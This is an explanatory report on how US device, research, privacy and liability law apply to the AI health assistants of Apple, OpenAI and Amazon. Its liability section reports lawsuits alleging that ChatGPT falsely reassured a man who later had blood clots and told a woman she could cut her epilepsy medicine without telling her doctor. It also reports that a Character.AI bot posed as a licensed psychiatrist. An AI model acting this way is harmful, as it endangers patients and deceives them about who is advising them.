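The FDA issued a revised version of this guidance on 6 January and made a small correction on 29 January. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions that weren't in the law, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) calls the January changes to the two policies "somewhat deregulatory",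 but the changes didn't extend the exemption for doctors' software to consumer software.

### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

A chatbot that no exclusion covers may still not need the FDA's permission. The agency uses enforcement discretion for some low-risk devices, which means it doesn't intend to enforce the rules even though they apply.

The FDA's examples include software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a provider, and a questionnaire that recommends the most suitable type of healthcare facility. Both resemble what a health assistant does when someone asks whether to worry about their pulse.

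But a checklist usually gives the same advice to everyone who ticks the same boxes. Generative AI accepts open-ended questions and can give different answers to similar ones, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes in its account of the FDA's latest proposals. This happened in the two headache conversations in the Oxford study. The FDA could reasonably decide that its policy on checklists doesn't cover such a system.

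Enforcement discretion also gives companies little long-term security, because the FDA can change its policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies to reassess tools they have considered covered by such discretion or outside the FDA's authority, especially patient-facing apps that give health information, "even if framed as educational".

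### How the three assistants compare

The FDA doesn't appear to have announced a decision on any of the three assistants. Based on its guidance, their main functions would probably fall into these categories:

| Function | Offered by | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a disease in general terms | All three | Not a device |
| Show heart-rate trends and suggest more sleep | Apple, ChatGPT Health | General wellness |
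| Explain the user's own lab result | All three | Unclear |
| Advise how urgently to seek care | All three, to different extents | Device, though perhaps under enforcement discretion |
| Send a renewal request to a clinician | Amazon | Probably administrative |
| Diagnose a disease or choose a treatment | None, according to the companies | Device |

Congress excluded software that only stores or displays lab results from the definition of a medical device, so an app can show someone their thyroid result without becoming one. If the app adds that the result is below the laboratory's range and explains what the thyroid does, the company can still call this education. Telling the user "You have an overactive thyroid" is a diagnosis. A health assistant might well write something in between, such as "This result could explain your faster pulse", and the status of that sentence is hard to determine.

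Amazon's Health AI goes furthest in advising users how urgently they need care, because it recommends a level of care and can book the appointment. ChatGPT also urges some users to see a clinician, while Apple promises only guardrails for concerning questions. But a participant in Apple's study can still ask whether to worry, and if the app replies that a faster pulse is probably harmless, it has given advice about urgency without triggering a guardrail.

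Of the three companies, only Amazon handles prescriptions. A One Medical clinician decides whether to renew them, which protects both the patient and Amazon. If Health AI approved renewals or changed doses itself, it would be making treatment decisions, which are much harder to describe as administrative work.

The FDA doesn't count doctors as manufacturers when they make an app only for their own practice, including a group practice or telehealth network. Amazon might also cite this exception, but it probably doesn't cover Health AI, because Amazon offers the chatbot to customers who have never been One Medical patients.

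### What the FDA would require of a device

The Congressional Research Service reported in June that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none that used generative AI. More recently, MedTech Dive also found no device on the market that uses generative AI in a regulated way. In March, the FDA gave breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's patient-facing generative AI app, which can speed up its review but doesn't permit the company to sell it.

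Most AI devices reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The maker of a health chatbot would have trouble doing this without an authorised generative AI device to compare it with. The maker could instead use the FDA's route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. A high-risk device would need full approval, based on clinical evidence.

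The company would also have to register with the FDA, follow its quality rules and report adverse events. These reports could help uncover rare harms, which even a study of 200,000 people can easily miss.

If the FDA regulated ChatGPT Health as a device, updates would be another burden for OpenAI. The agency generally requires a new submission for significant changes to a device, unless they follow a plan it has already authorised. OpenAI would therefore need to agree a plan with the FDA in advance for changes such as October's move to new models, or submit them for review.

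### Does it matter that Apple calls it a study?

Apple doesn't avoid device law by offering its chatbot as research. Calling it a study makes no difference if the app isn't a device, and if it is one, the rules on investigational devices apply. Under the FDA's 2022 policy, people who make medical apps only for research don't have to register or list them, but may be subject to the investigational device rules instead.

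The investigational rules let a company test a device on people before the FDA authorises it for sale. If the device could pose a serious risk to participants, the company needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research to protect the people in it. A lower-risk study generally needs only the IRB's approval, though the company still has to obtain consent, monitor the study and keep records. During testing, the company can't market the device or claim it is safe or effective.

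Some low-risk tests are exempt from most of these rules, including tests of consumers' preferences that don't put participants at risk and aren't meant to establish safety or effectiveness. Apple's questions about trust and comprehension resemble preference testing in some ways, but participants can act on the app's answers, so Apple would have to show that this doesn't put them at risk. Apple doesn't say in its announcement whether it considers the app a device or has consulted the FDA.

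Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* says that a study's aims, participants and outcomes all help determine whether it counts as device research. If Apple asks participants whether an answer was clear, it can plausibly say it is studying communication. Testing whether the app correctly identified which participants with a fast pulse needed emergency care would measure how well it performs triage. Such a test would provide much better evidence of whether the chatbot is safe, but it would also look much more like a study of a medical device.

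If the app were a device, Apple would probably be its manufacturer, because the FDA uses that term for a company that designs an app or sets its specifications. Making the iPhone and distributing ChatGPT through the App Store doesn't make Apple the manufacturer of ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence's status is less clear, because it supplies the clinical AI but Apple designed the app.

### What the FDA is considering

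On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. Explaining what a resting heart rate is would rank low on both measures. Telling someone with signs of a blood clot to stay at home would rank high on the second, even though the chatbot would not be acting on its own.

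Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which health chatbots are devices. The FDA acknowledges that some generative AI functions in healthcare may fall outside its focus, but doesn't say which. It also says that agents may or may not be devices. This leaves Amazon with little guidance on Health AI's bookings and renewals.

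According to the paper, the FDA would evaluate the finished product, not only the model inside it. If it regulated Apple's app, tests of OpenEvidence alone would not be enough, because Apple rewrites OpenEvidence's material before participants see it. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release if the company monitored the product closely afterward. That could suit OpenAI and Amazon, which already have many users to monitor.

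The FDA is also considering competence tests loosely modelled on how human clinicians qualify, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Such tests suit a chatbot better than a single accuracy score, because a doctor can know every cause of a fast pulse and still not be ready to see patients if they never ask about fainting.

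The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the comments came from patients, providers and medical technology companies, among others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported judging risk on two measures but asked the FDA not to apply the term "device" to tools outside the legal definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

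The rules haven't changed yet. The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it isn't proposing any policy changes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and issued its main guidance years later. Apple could finish a year-long study before the FDA decides how to treat the kind of chatbot Apple is testing.

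### Device law in Europe

In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its maker's intended purpose, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside body's approval before release. This requirement, like privacy law, may be one reason OpenAI left the European Economic Area out of its January launch, though the company hasn't explained the decision. European law can't be the reason the July release excluded countries such as Canada and Australia.

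### Is Apple less exposed than its rivals?

Apple has some advantages over OpenAI and Amazon. It makes narrower claims, and its app doesn't book appointments or handle prescriptions. It also limits enrolment and asks participants to consent to research. If the FDA decided that the app was a device, Apple could try to continue under the investigational rules, while OpenAI and Amazon would have to defend products already available to the public. The FDA also has less reason to act quickly against a limited study than against a service that reaches millions.

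The legal definition of a medical device depends on what the software is for, not how many people use it. Apple's app answers many of the same questions as ChatGPT Health and can use the same kinds of heart-rate and lab data. All three companies rely on similar disclaimers. If a participant in Apple's study and a ChatGPT user both receive the reply "your thyroid result could explain your faster pulse", Apple can't easily argue that its reply is education and OpenAI's is a diagnosis.

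Apple's advantage is therefore mostly practical. It has made fewer claims that the FDA could cite against it, and it would have less to withdraw if the agency objected. That advantage would shrink if Apple released the chatbot to every iPhone owner, because the company could no longer limit enrolment or call the app investigational. Apple would also need to describe the product in ways that attract users, and the FDA would treat those descriptions as evidence of what Apple intended.

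## Research consent and health privacy law

Participants in the Apple study sign a research consent form, while users of ChatGPT Health or Amazon Health AI accept a company's terms. Research rules can give participants protections that customers don't have, such as review by an ethics board. How privacy law applies, by contrast, depends mostly on who holds the data.

### Which research rules bind Apple

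The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, bind studies that a federal agency conducts or funds. Apple hasn't announced any federal funding, so the Common Rule probably doesn't bind its study directly. Many universities follow the rule in all their research, but Apple hasn't named a university helping to run this study.

Apple may have to provide similar protections anyway. The FDA's own rules on consent and ethics review would apply if the study app were an investigational device. Maryland requires all research on people, including company-funded research, to follow the federal rules. Apple is recruiting across the United States, so it probably has to meet that standard for participants in Maryland, and it would have little reason to treat participants elsewhere differently.

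Apple's App Store rules also require any app that conducts health research on people to obtain their consent and get approval from an independent ethics board, whether or not the developer used ResearchKit. Developers must show proof of the approval if Apple asks. Apple can remove another company's app for breaking this rule, but in this study it would be enforcing the rule on itself. In its privacy policy for health study apps, Apple (2020) refers to an "independent third party institutional review board", so outside review appears to be its normal practice.

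### What an ethics board does

Under the Common Rule, an IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board checks that the researchers have reduced the risks where they can and that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks. It also checks that they choose participants fairly, protect their privacy and obtain proper consent. It can demand changes before a study starts and suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

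The main physical risk in Apple's study is a wrong answer that delays care. A review board might ask how the app responds to someone who reports fainting, how Apple would learn that a participant was hospitalized, and who can pause the study. Researchers normally have to report unexpected harm to the board. Apple says its study apps may collect information about adverse events, so it may already have a way to receive such reports, although it didn't describe one when it announced the study.

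A review board's approval does not guarantee that a study is safe. Boards rely heavily on what researchers tell them and seldom monitor a study from day to day. Companies often pay commercial boards to review their research, which gives those boards a reason to keep their clients happy.

Under federal rules, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks of the research. If Apple learned that a warm tone makes people trust wrong answers, the board would consider how to protect the participants who received those answers, but not whether Apple later used a warm tone in a product.

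### What participants agree to

Federal rules require a consent form to begin with the information that would most help someone decide whether to join. The form must explain the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and benefits, and any alternatives that might suit the person better. It must also describe how the researchers will keep data confidential, give a contact for questions and make clear that joining is voluntary. For studies with more than minimal risk, it must explain whether injured participants can get compensation or treatment.

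A useful consent form would warn the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70 that the app could wrongly reassure them and lead them to put off seeing a doctor. Terms of service may include a similar warning, but few customers read them, and no ethics board has checked whether an ordinary person could understand them.

If the consent form conflicts with Apple's general policy for study apps, the consent form takes priority. In its *Consumer Health Personal Data Privacy Policy* (2024), Apple promises to use measurements from its health studies only for purposes the participant consented to.

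Those purposes can be broad. Apple's policy for study apps lists developing "health-related products" among the possible uses of coded data, in which a random code replaces the participant's contact details. A participant could therefore agree to research on trust and to product development with one signature.

Coded data isn't anonymous, because someone can still connect the code to a person. Apple says its own systems receive only coded data, except in some cases when a participant asks for technical support. A contractor may review identifiable data when Apple's duties as the study's sponsor require it, and other members of the study team may also keep identifiable data.

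### Leaving the study

Participants can leave at any time by following the steps in the consent form, but Apple warns that deleting the app doesn't withdraw them. After they withdraw, Apple stops collecting new data and stops contacting them, except about a "serious, actionable medical need".

Apple may keep and use the data it has already collected from people who leave the study. Federal research rules generally allow this because the results would make the chatbot look better than it was if people who received bad answers could remove their data when they left.

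ChatGPT Health users can have more of their data deleted, including synced records and past conversations, than participants in Apple's study can. Someone who mainly wants to be able to take their data back may be better off as a customer than as a research participant.

### Certificates of confidentiality

US researchers can protect sensitive data from courts with a certificate of confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. The certificate bars them from handing over identifiable data in response to a subpoena or court order unless the participant consents. NIH-funded studies receive one automatically, and privately funded studies can apply.

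Apple didn't mention a certificate when it announced the study. Its policy for study apps allows it to disclose data in response to subpoenas and court orders, for national security, or for "other issues of public importance". Researchers who hold a certificate are supposed to tell participants in the consent form, so participants can check the form before sharing any data.

Suppose a participant tells the app about dizzy spells and later has a car accident. If the study had no Certificate of Confidentiality, the other driver's lawyer could seek the conversation as evidence. Apple's use of codes in place of names would make the conversation harder to find, but the lawyer could also ask whoever can match the code to the participant. Even a certificate wouldn't protect a copy on the participant's phone.

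### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Whether it protects a medical record depends on who holds the record. If a patient sends ChatGPT a copy of a thyroid test result from a hospital, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but generally not OpenAI's.

According to Medical Economics' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health, directly linking patient portals to the AI chatbot* (2026), OpenAI's head of health, Nate Gross, said at a press briefing before the January announcement that HIPAA applies in clinical and professional settings, not to consumer products.

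HIPAA doesn't normally cover Apple's study data either. In a description of its separate Research app, Apple says it stores shared data in a system designed to meet HIPAA's technical safeguards. Those safeguards concern security and don't give participants the legal rights that HIPAA gives patients.

Amazon is in a different position because One Medical is a healthcare provider and Amazon Pharmacy fills prescriptions. But Amazon also holds health-related data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Amazon's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Disclosure* (2025) separates patients' information at those two businesses from the other health data Amazon collects. For example, HIPAA covers a blood pressure reading in a One Medical doctor's notes, but probably not a record that the same person bought a blood pressure monitor. It is less clear whether HIPAA covers a conversation with a shopper who never becomes a patient,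 although Amazon says it holds all Health AI conversations in a HIPAA-compliant environment.

HIPAA doesn't ban AI training. It lets providers use patients' information to improve the care they give, and the law no longer applies to data they have properly de-identified. They can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

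Amazon's promise to train Health AI on patterns "without directly identifying information" is looser than HIPAA's standard for de-identified data. Data with no names but with exact visit dates could fit Amazon's description and might still count as identifiable under HIPAA. According to Fierce Healthcare, Amazon executives say the company uses protected information only for purposes HIPAA permits, so such training could be lawful even if the data isn't fully de-identified.

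### Promises the FTC can enforce

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. It could therefore act if Apple broke its promise not to train AI models on study data, or if OpenAI broke its promise not to sell health data. In 2023, the prescription discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google despite promising not to.

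The GoodRx case was the first under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers electronic health records that HIPAA doesn't cover, that people manage for themselves and that can draw on several sources. ChatGPT Health probably qualifies, since it can combine hospital records with Apple Health data. If hackers took unsecured health data, or OpenAI shared it without permission, the company would have to notify affected users within 60 days. It would also have to tell the FTC and, in larger cases, the media.

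The rule may also cover Apple's app, because the app can combine HealthKit data with what participants enter. Apple could argue that the app is a research tool and not a record that people manage for themselves. One Medical follows HIPAA's separate rule on breaches.

Companies can change their promises, but the FTC has warned them against quietly loosening privacy terms and applying the new terms to data they already hold. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected health data, and it has since weakened that promise. The FTC would have a stronger case if OpenAI trained on conversations from July than if it applied the change only to new conversations.

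The FTC has to decide to bring such a case, though. Users can't sue under the law that bans deceptive practices or under HIPAA, so they have to rely on a regulator or on state law.

### What state laws add

Washington's My Health My Data Act gives people more direct control. A company needs a person's consent to collect or share health data beyond what is necessary for a service they requested. To sell the data, it needs their signed authorisation. People can demand that a company delete their data, and they can sue companies that break the law. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let people sue under it.

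Apple explains that Washington's law defines health data to include data that may identify someone's health status, while Nevada's covers data that a company uses to identify it. A month of heart-rate readings that a company stores but never analyses might therefore count in Washington but not in Nevada. OpenAI accepts that some information users give ChatGPT Health may fall under both laws.

Washington's law exempts information that HIPAA protects, so it adds little for One Medical patients. It also exempts data from research that follows the federal standards for protecting participants. As a result, ChatGPT users in Washington may have a legal right to deletion that participants in Apple's study lack.

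Apple's own policies leave some doubt about this. Its consumer health data policy lists heart-rate data from its studies among the information that may fall under the state laws, and explains how to request deletion. But Apple reserves the right in its study app policy to keep data after someone withdraws. A participant would need to read the consent form to know which policy applies.

Most states have no comparable health-data law, but some have other protections. California's medical confidentiality law, for instance, treats companies that offer certain apps for managing medical information as healthcare providers. The law could apply to ChatGPT Health, which stores users' records and lets them correct their lists of conditions and medicines.

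### One thyroid test in three systems

If the person whose heart rate rose has a thyroid test at a hospital and shares the result with all three systems, HIPAA still covers the hospital's original. The table shows what probably happens to each new copy. Its answers about training come from the companies' own statements.

| | Apple study | ChatGPT Health | Amazon Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the copy? | Apple, in coded form, and possibly its contractors and OpenEvidence | OpenAI and possibly its contractors | One Medical and possibly its contractors |
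| Which law applies? | FTC law, research rules where they apply, and possibly state health-data laws | FTC law and state health-data laws | HIPAA |
| May it train AI models? | No | Not the synced result, but a conversation about it may, depending on the user's settings | Only as patterns without directly identifying information |
| Could a court order it produced? | Yes, unless Apple has a certificate of confidentiality | Yes | Yes |

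HIPAA sets conditions on what One Medical can give a court. If a judge orders One Medical to produce the thyroid result, it may hand over only what the order specifies. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a judge's order, One Medical generally needs evidence that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient, so the patient can object, or has sought an order restricting how others can use the data. OpenAI's health privacy notice allows disclosure to meet legal obligations but includes no promise to tell the user first.

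### What privacy advocates object to

Much of the criticism has focused on ChatGPT Health because it moves medical records from HIPAA-covered providers to OpenAI, which HIPAA doesn't cover. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called this "dangerous" in The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. She argued that without a comprehensive US privacy law, OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time.

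OpenAI's conduct since then partly supports her. In January, OpenAI promised to keep Health strictly separate from other chats, but by July it no longer did. It announced the change and gave users ways to limit it, but someone who had joined the waitlist because of the January promise would have received a different product.

Research consent offers better protection against such changes. If Apple follows the federal research rules, it needs an outside review board's approval before it changes the study, except to remove an immediate danger. It may also have to ask participants to consent again. Apple has publicly promised not to train a model on participants' conversations, and under those rules it would have to persuade the board to let it break that promise.

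A Startup Fortune commentary, reproduced in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), argues that hospitals can't sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, while OpenAI faces "no such federal constraint". This is too strong, because OpenAI has promised not to sell health data and the FTC could act if it did. Still, a hospital needs the patient's permission for such a sale even if it has made no such promise.

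Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that OpenAI's interest in advertising makes it crucial to keep health data separate from what ChatGPT remembers from other conversations. That separation is now optional, though OpenAI says it doesn't use connected health data to target ads.

The Record also mentions 23andMe, the genetic testing company that went bankrupt and offered its customers' data for sale. Apple's study participants face some of this risk too, because Apple, like OpenAI, reserves the right to transfer personal data in a merger or sale. Neither company looks likely to go bankrupt soon.

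Advocates also worry about police and courts gaining access to health data. Crawford asked whether OpenAI simply hands over this data when law enforcement requests it, and whether it tells the user. The question is especially serious for people who share information about reproductive health. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) notes that access to reproductive and gender-affirming care is under threat at the state and federal levels.

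Users can also lose privacy in lawsuits that do not involve them. Axios reports that news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright obtained millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was meant to delete after 30 days. OpenAI acknowledges that courts can obtain data from ChatGPT Health. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a legal privilege for sensitive conversations with AI, like the one that protects what patients tell their doctors. Doctor-patient privilege has exceptions, such as when a patient makes their own health part of a case by suing over an injury.

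## Who is liable when an answer causes harm

Suppose a 52-year-old man feels a dull pressure in his chest on a Sunday evening and asks an AI health assistant about it. It replies that he has probably strained a muscle and can wait until morning to see how he feels. He goes to bed, and on Monday an ambulance takes him to hospital with a heart attack that began the evening before. He survives with permanent heart damage.

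To get compensation, someone harmed by an answer has to bring one or more legal claims, most of them under state law, and prove every part of each. Showing that the answer was wrong is not enough.

| Claim | What he must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed him reasonable care, didn't take it, and so caused his injury |
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in its design caused his injury |
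| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a better warning would have prevented the injury |
| Deceptive marketing | The company misled consumers, and he lost money or property as a result |
| Malpractice | A clinician who was treating him fell below professional standards and so caused his injury |

No US court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for wrong medical advice. For now, an injured user's chances in court depend on older rules, a few early rulings and pending suits.

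### Proving that the answer caused the injury

Companies generally owe reasonable care to the people they expect to use their products, and all three companies invite health questions. OpenAI has denied owing a duty in a very different case, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. That argument would be much weaker here, because the injured man is the user and described the danger himself.

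He would then have to show that the company was careless. One wrong answer doesn't prove this, but chest pain is among the first emergencies any developer should test. His lawyers could demand the company's test results and internal messages in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Causation may be harder to prove. He has to show that he would have gone to hospital on Sunday without the false reassurance, and that treatment then would have prevented at least some of the damage. Cardiologists can testify about the damage, since heart muscle dies over several hours when its blood supply stops. But in the Oxford study, people without a chatbot were no better at choosing the right course of action than those with one, so the company could argue that he would have gone to bed anyway. A message like "my wife wants to drive me to the ER" would help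 him by suggesting that the answer changed his mind.

The company could also argue that he was partly to blame. If the answer told him to call 911 when the pain spread, and he ignored that advice, a jury might find him 30% at fault. In most states, that would cut a $500,000 award to $350,000. In a few, including Maryland, he would get nothing on a negligence claim.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product no matter how careful it was. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that this law has traditionally covered tangible products, not services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service.

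The leading ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let his mother's product liability claims go ahead, Futurism reported. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning, which other courts don't have to follow.

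The ruling also leaves a problem for the man with chest pain. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by Bosman, Park and Robinson, notes that the ruling distinguishes the app from the "ideas or expressions within the app". A wrong medical answer looks more like an idea than a faulty part. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, after two readers relied on it to pick mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the information in the book wasn't a product.

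He would therefore do better to challenge the system's design than the sentence about a strained muscle. Apple's guardrails, OpenAI's emergency training and Amazon's auditor agents are all safeguards that should have caught his message. He could argue that a safer design was available, such as a fixed rule that answers any mention of chest pressure with advice to call 911. The company would reply that this would send many people with heartburn to emergency departments. In California, once he shows that the design caused his injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

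He has an advantage over some people who sue technology companies, because his injury is physical. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a federal ruling that dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for product liability.

If a court decides that the chatbot is a service, a person harmed by its answer can still sue for negligence. SCOCAblog reports that in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

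### The suits over medical advice

*Winters v. OpenAI*, from July 2026, is the pending case most like the hypothetical. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, had shared his medical records with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, told him to stay in a recliner, and told him not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs.

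Winters says his doctors told him his immobility had probably caused the clots. If he can prove this, he may have an easier case than the man with chest pain, because the advice would have helped cause his illness as well as delaying his treatment. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

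Other plaintiffs make related allegations, none of which a court has tested at trial:

| Suit | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* | Advice on drug doses and combinations led to a student's fatal overdose | Filed in May 2026 |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | False reassurance and advice to stay still led to blood clots | Filed in July 2026, now among the coordinated ChatGPT cases |
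| Rosenthal's suit against OpenAI | Advice on medicines and doses led to a mental health crisis | Reported in October 2026 |
| *Wan v. OpenAI* | A plan to reduce epilepsy medicine led to a fatal seizure | Filed on 27 October 2026 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes Winters's suit as the first known case to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on how such cases are defined. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the Turner-Scott suit, filed two months earlier, also accuses ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence.

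David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, asked ChatGPT whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor, and it replied that she absolutely could. In both cases, the chatbot allegedly encouraged someone to depart from a doctor's instructions. The companies' standard advice to consult a clinician wouldn't prevent such harm, because both patients already had one.

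A San Francisco court is handling many of the suits against OpenAI together. The coordination began in February 2026 with twelve cases, most of them about suicide or delusions (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). This lets one judge manage trial preparation and settle shared legal questions, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable. An early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of these cases, including Winters's.

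The descriptions of these medical suits don't attribute any injury to ChatGPT Health, Amazon Health AI or the Apple study. But Winters asks the court to order OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

### How far disclaimers help

Winters also claims that OpenAI failed to warn him properly. He says ChatGPT carried only a small label saying that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. He also says its answers included fewer disclaimers as the conversations went on.

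A clear, prominent warning is a good defence to this kind of claim, but it is less useful if the chatbot's answer contradicts it. The man with chest pain may have read that the chatbot can be wrong, but it then told him that his own pain was probably harmless. A jury could reasonably find that this specific statement influenced him more than the general warning.

A warning also doesn't generally excuse a defect that the company could reasonably have fixed. For example, small print is a poor substitute for a simple rule that would have caught most descriptions of a heart attack. A disclaimer that a chatbot doesn't diagnose is similarly weak, because a court can read the conversation and see whether it did.

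### Misleading claims about safety

State attorneys general can sue over deceptive marketing even if no injured user has sued. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite dangerous medical advice as one example, but their suits focus more on children. Florida made similar accusations in June, so courts in nine states may now consider them.

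An injured user would probably gain little from an unfair competition claim alone. California's law lets private plaintiffs recover money they lost and ask a court to change a business's practices, but not claim damages for a heart attack. All three health assistants are free, so it is unclear what the man has lost that he could recover. Winters argues that he paid OpenAI with his personal data. An Amazon customer who bought a $29 consultation could at least ask for the $29 back.

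Marketing statements can still support his other claims. Amazon's Prakash Bulusu wrote that Health AI was "designed from the ground up to be safe, trustworthy, and useful", according to Fierce Healthcare. A lawyer would read that sentence to the jury right after the chatbot's reply about a strained muscle. Apple's announcement is more cautious and would be less useful to a lawyer.

### Practising medicine without a licence

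California bans people from practising medicine without a licence. Since 1 January 2026, another California law has barred AI developers from using terms that falsely imply a licensed professional is providing the care or advice. Licensing boards enforce this second law and can ask a court to stop violations, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

Winters wants to use both laws in his own suit. In California, a court can presume a company was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The company then has to show it took due care. This would help the man with chest pain too, because he wouldn't need to work out from internal documents exactly what the company did wrong.

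But he would first have to show that the company broke one of the laws. The reply about a strained muscle doesn't claim to come from a doctor, so it probably doesn't break the law on implied licences. It is less clear whether the reply counts as practising medicine. A person who told strangers thousands of times a day what was causing their chest pain would have trouble calling it general education. OpenAI and the others could answer that the law was written for people who treat patients, not for software that explains possible causes.

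Pennsylvania is testing how far an older law reaches. On 1 May 2026, it sued Character Technologies under its Medical Practice Act rather than a new AI law (Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem*). The state alleges that a Character.AI chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). A company can break the Pennsylvania law merely by presenting itself as authorised to practise medicine, and the bar for proving this appears low, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026).

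Apple, OpenAI and Amazon are in a much better position than the maker of a chatbot that claims a licence it doesn't have, because they use disclaimers. Amazon has to be the most careful of the three, because its users can move from the AI to a real clinician. If a customer can't tell whether the AI or the clinician wrote a message, Amazon could imply that a licensed person gave advice that came from software.

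Other states have passed narrower laws. Illinois, for example, restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy, but that law wouldn't help someone with chest pain. ArentFox Schiff also advises developers and clinics to check new laws in Delaware and Tennessee.

### The law that protects websites

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for content someone else provides. If a member of a health forum writes that chest pressure is nothing to worry about, an injured reader generally can't sue the forum for publishing it. The protection doesn't cover content the website helped to create.

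Courts haven't settled how this applies to text from a language model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI is the publisher of its output. A company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. That argument is weak for the reply about a strained muscle, since nobody else wrote that sentence about this man. It is stronger when an assistant quotes an inaccurate medical article word for word.

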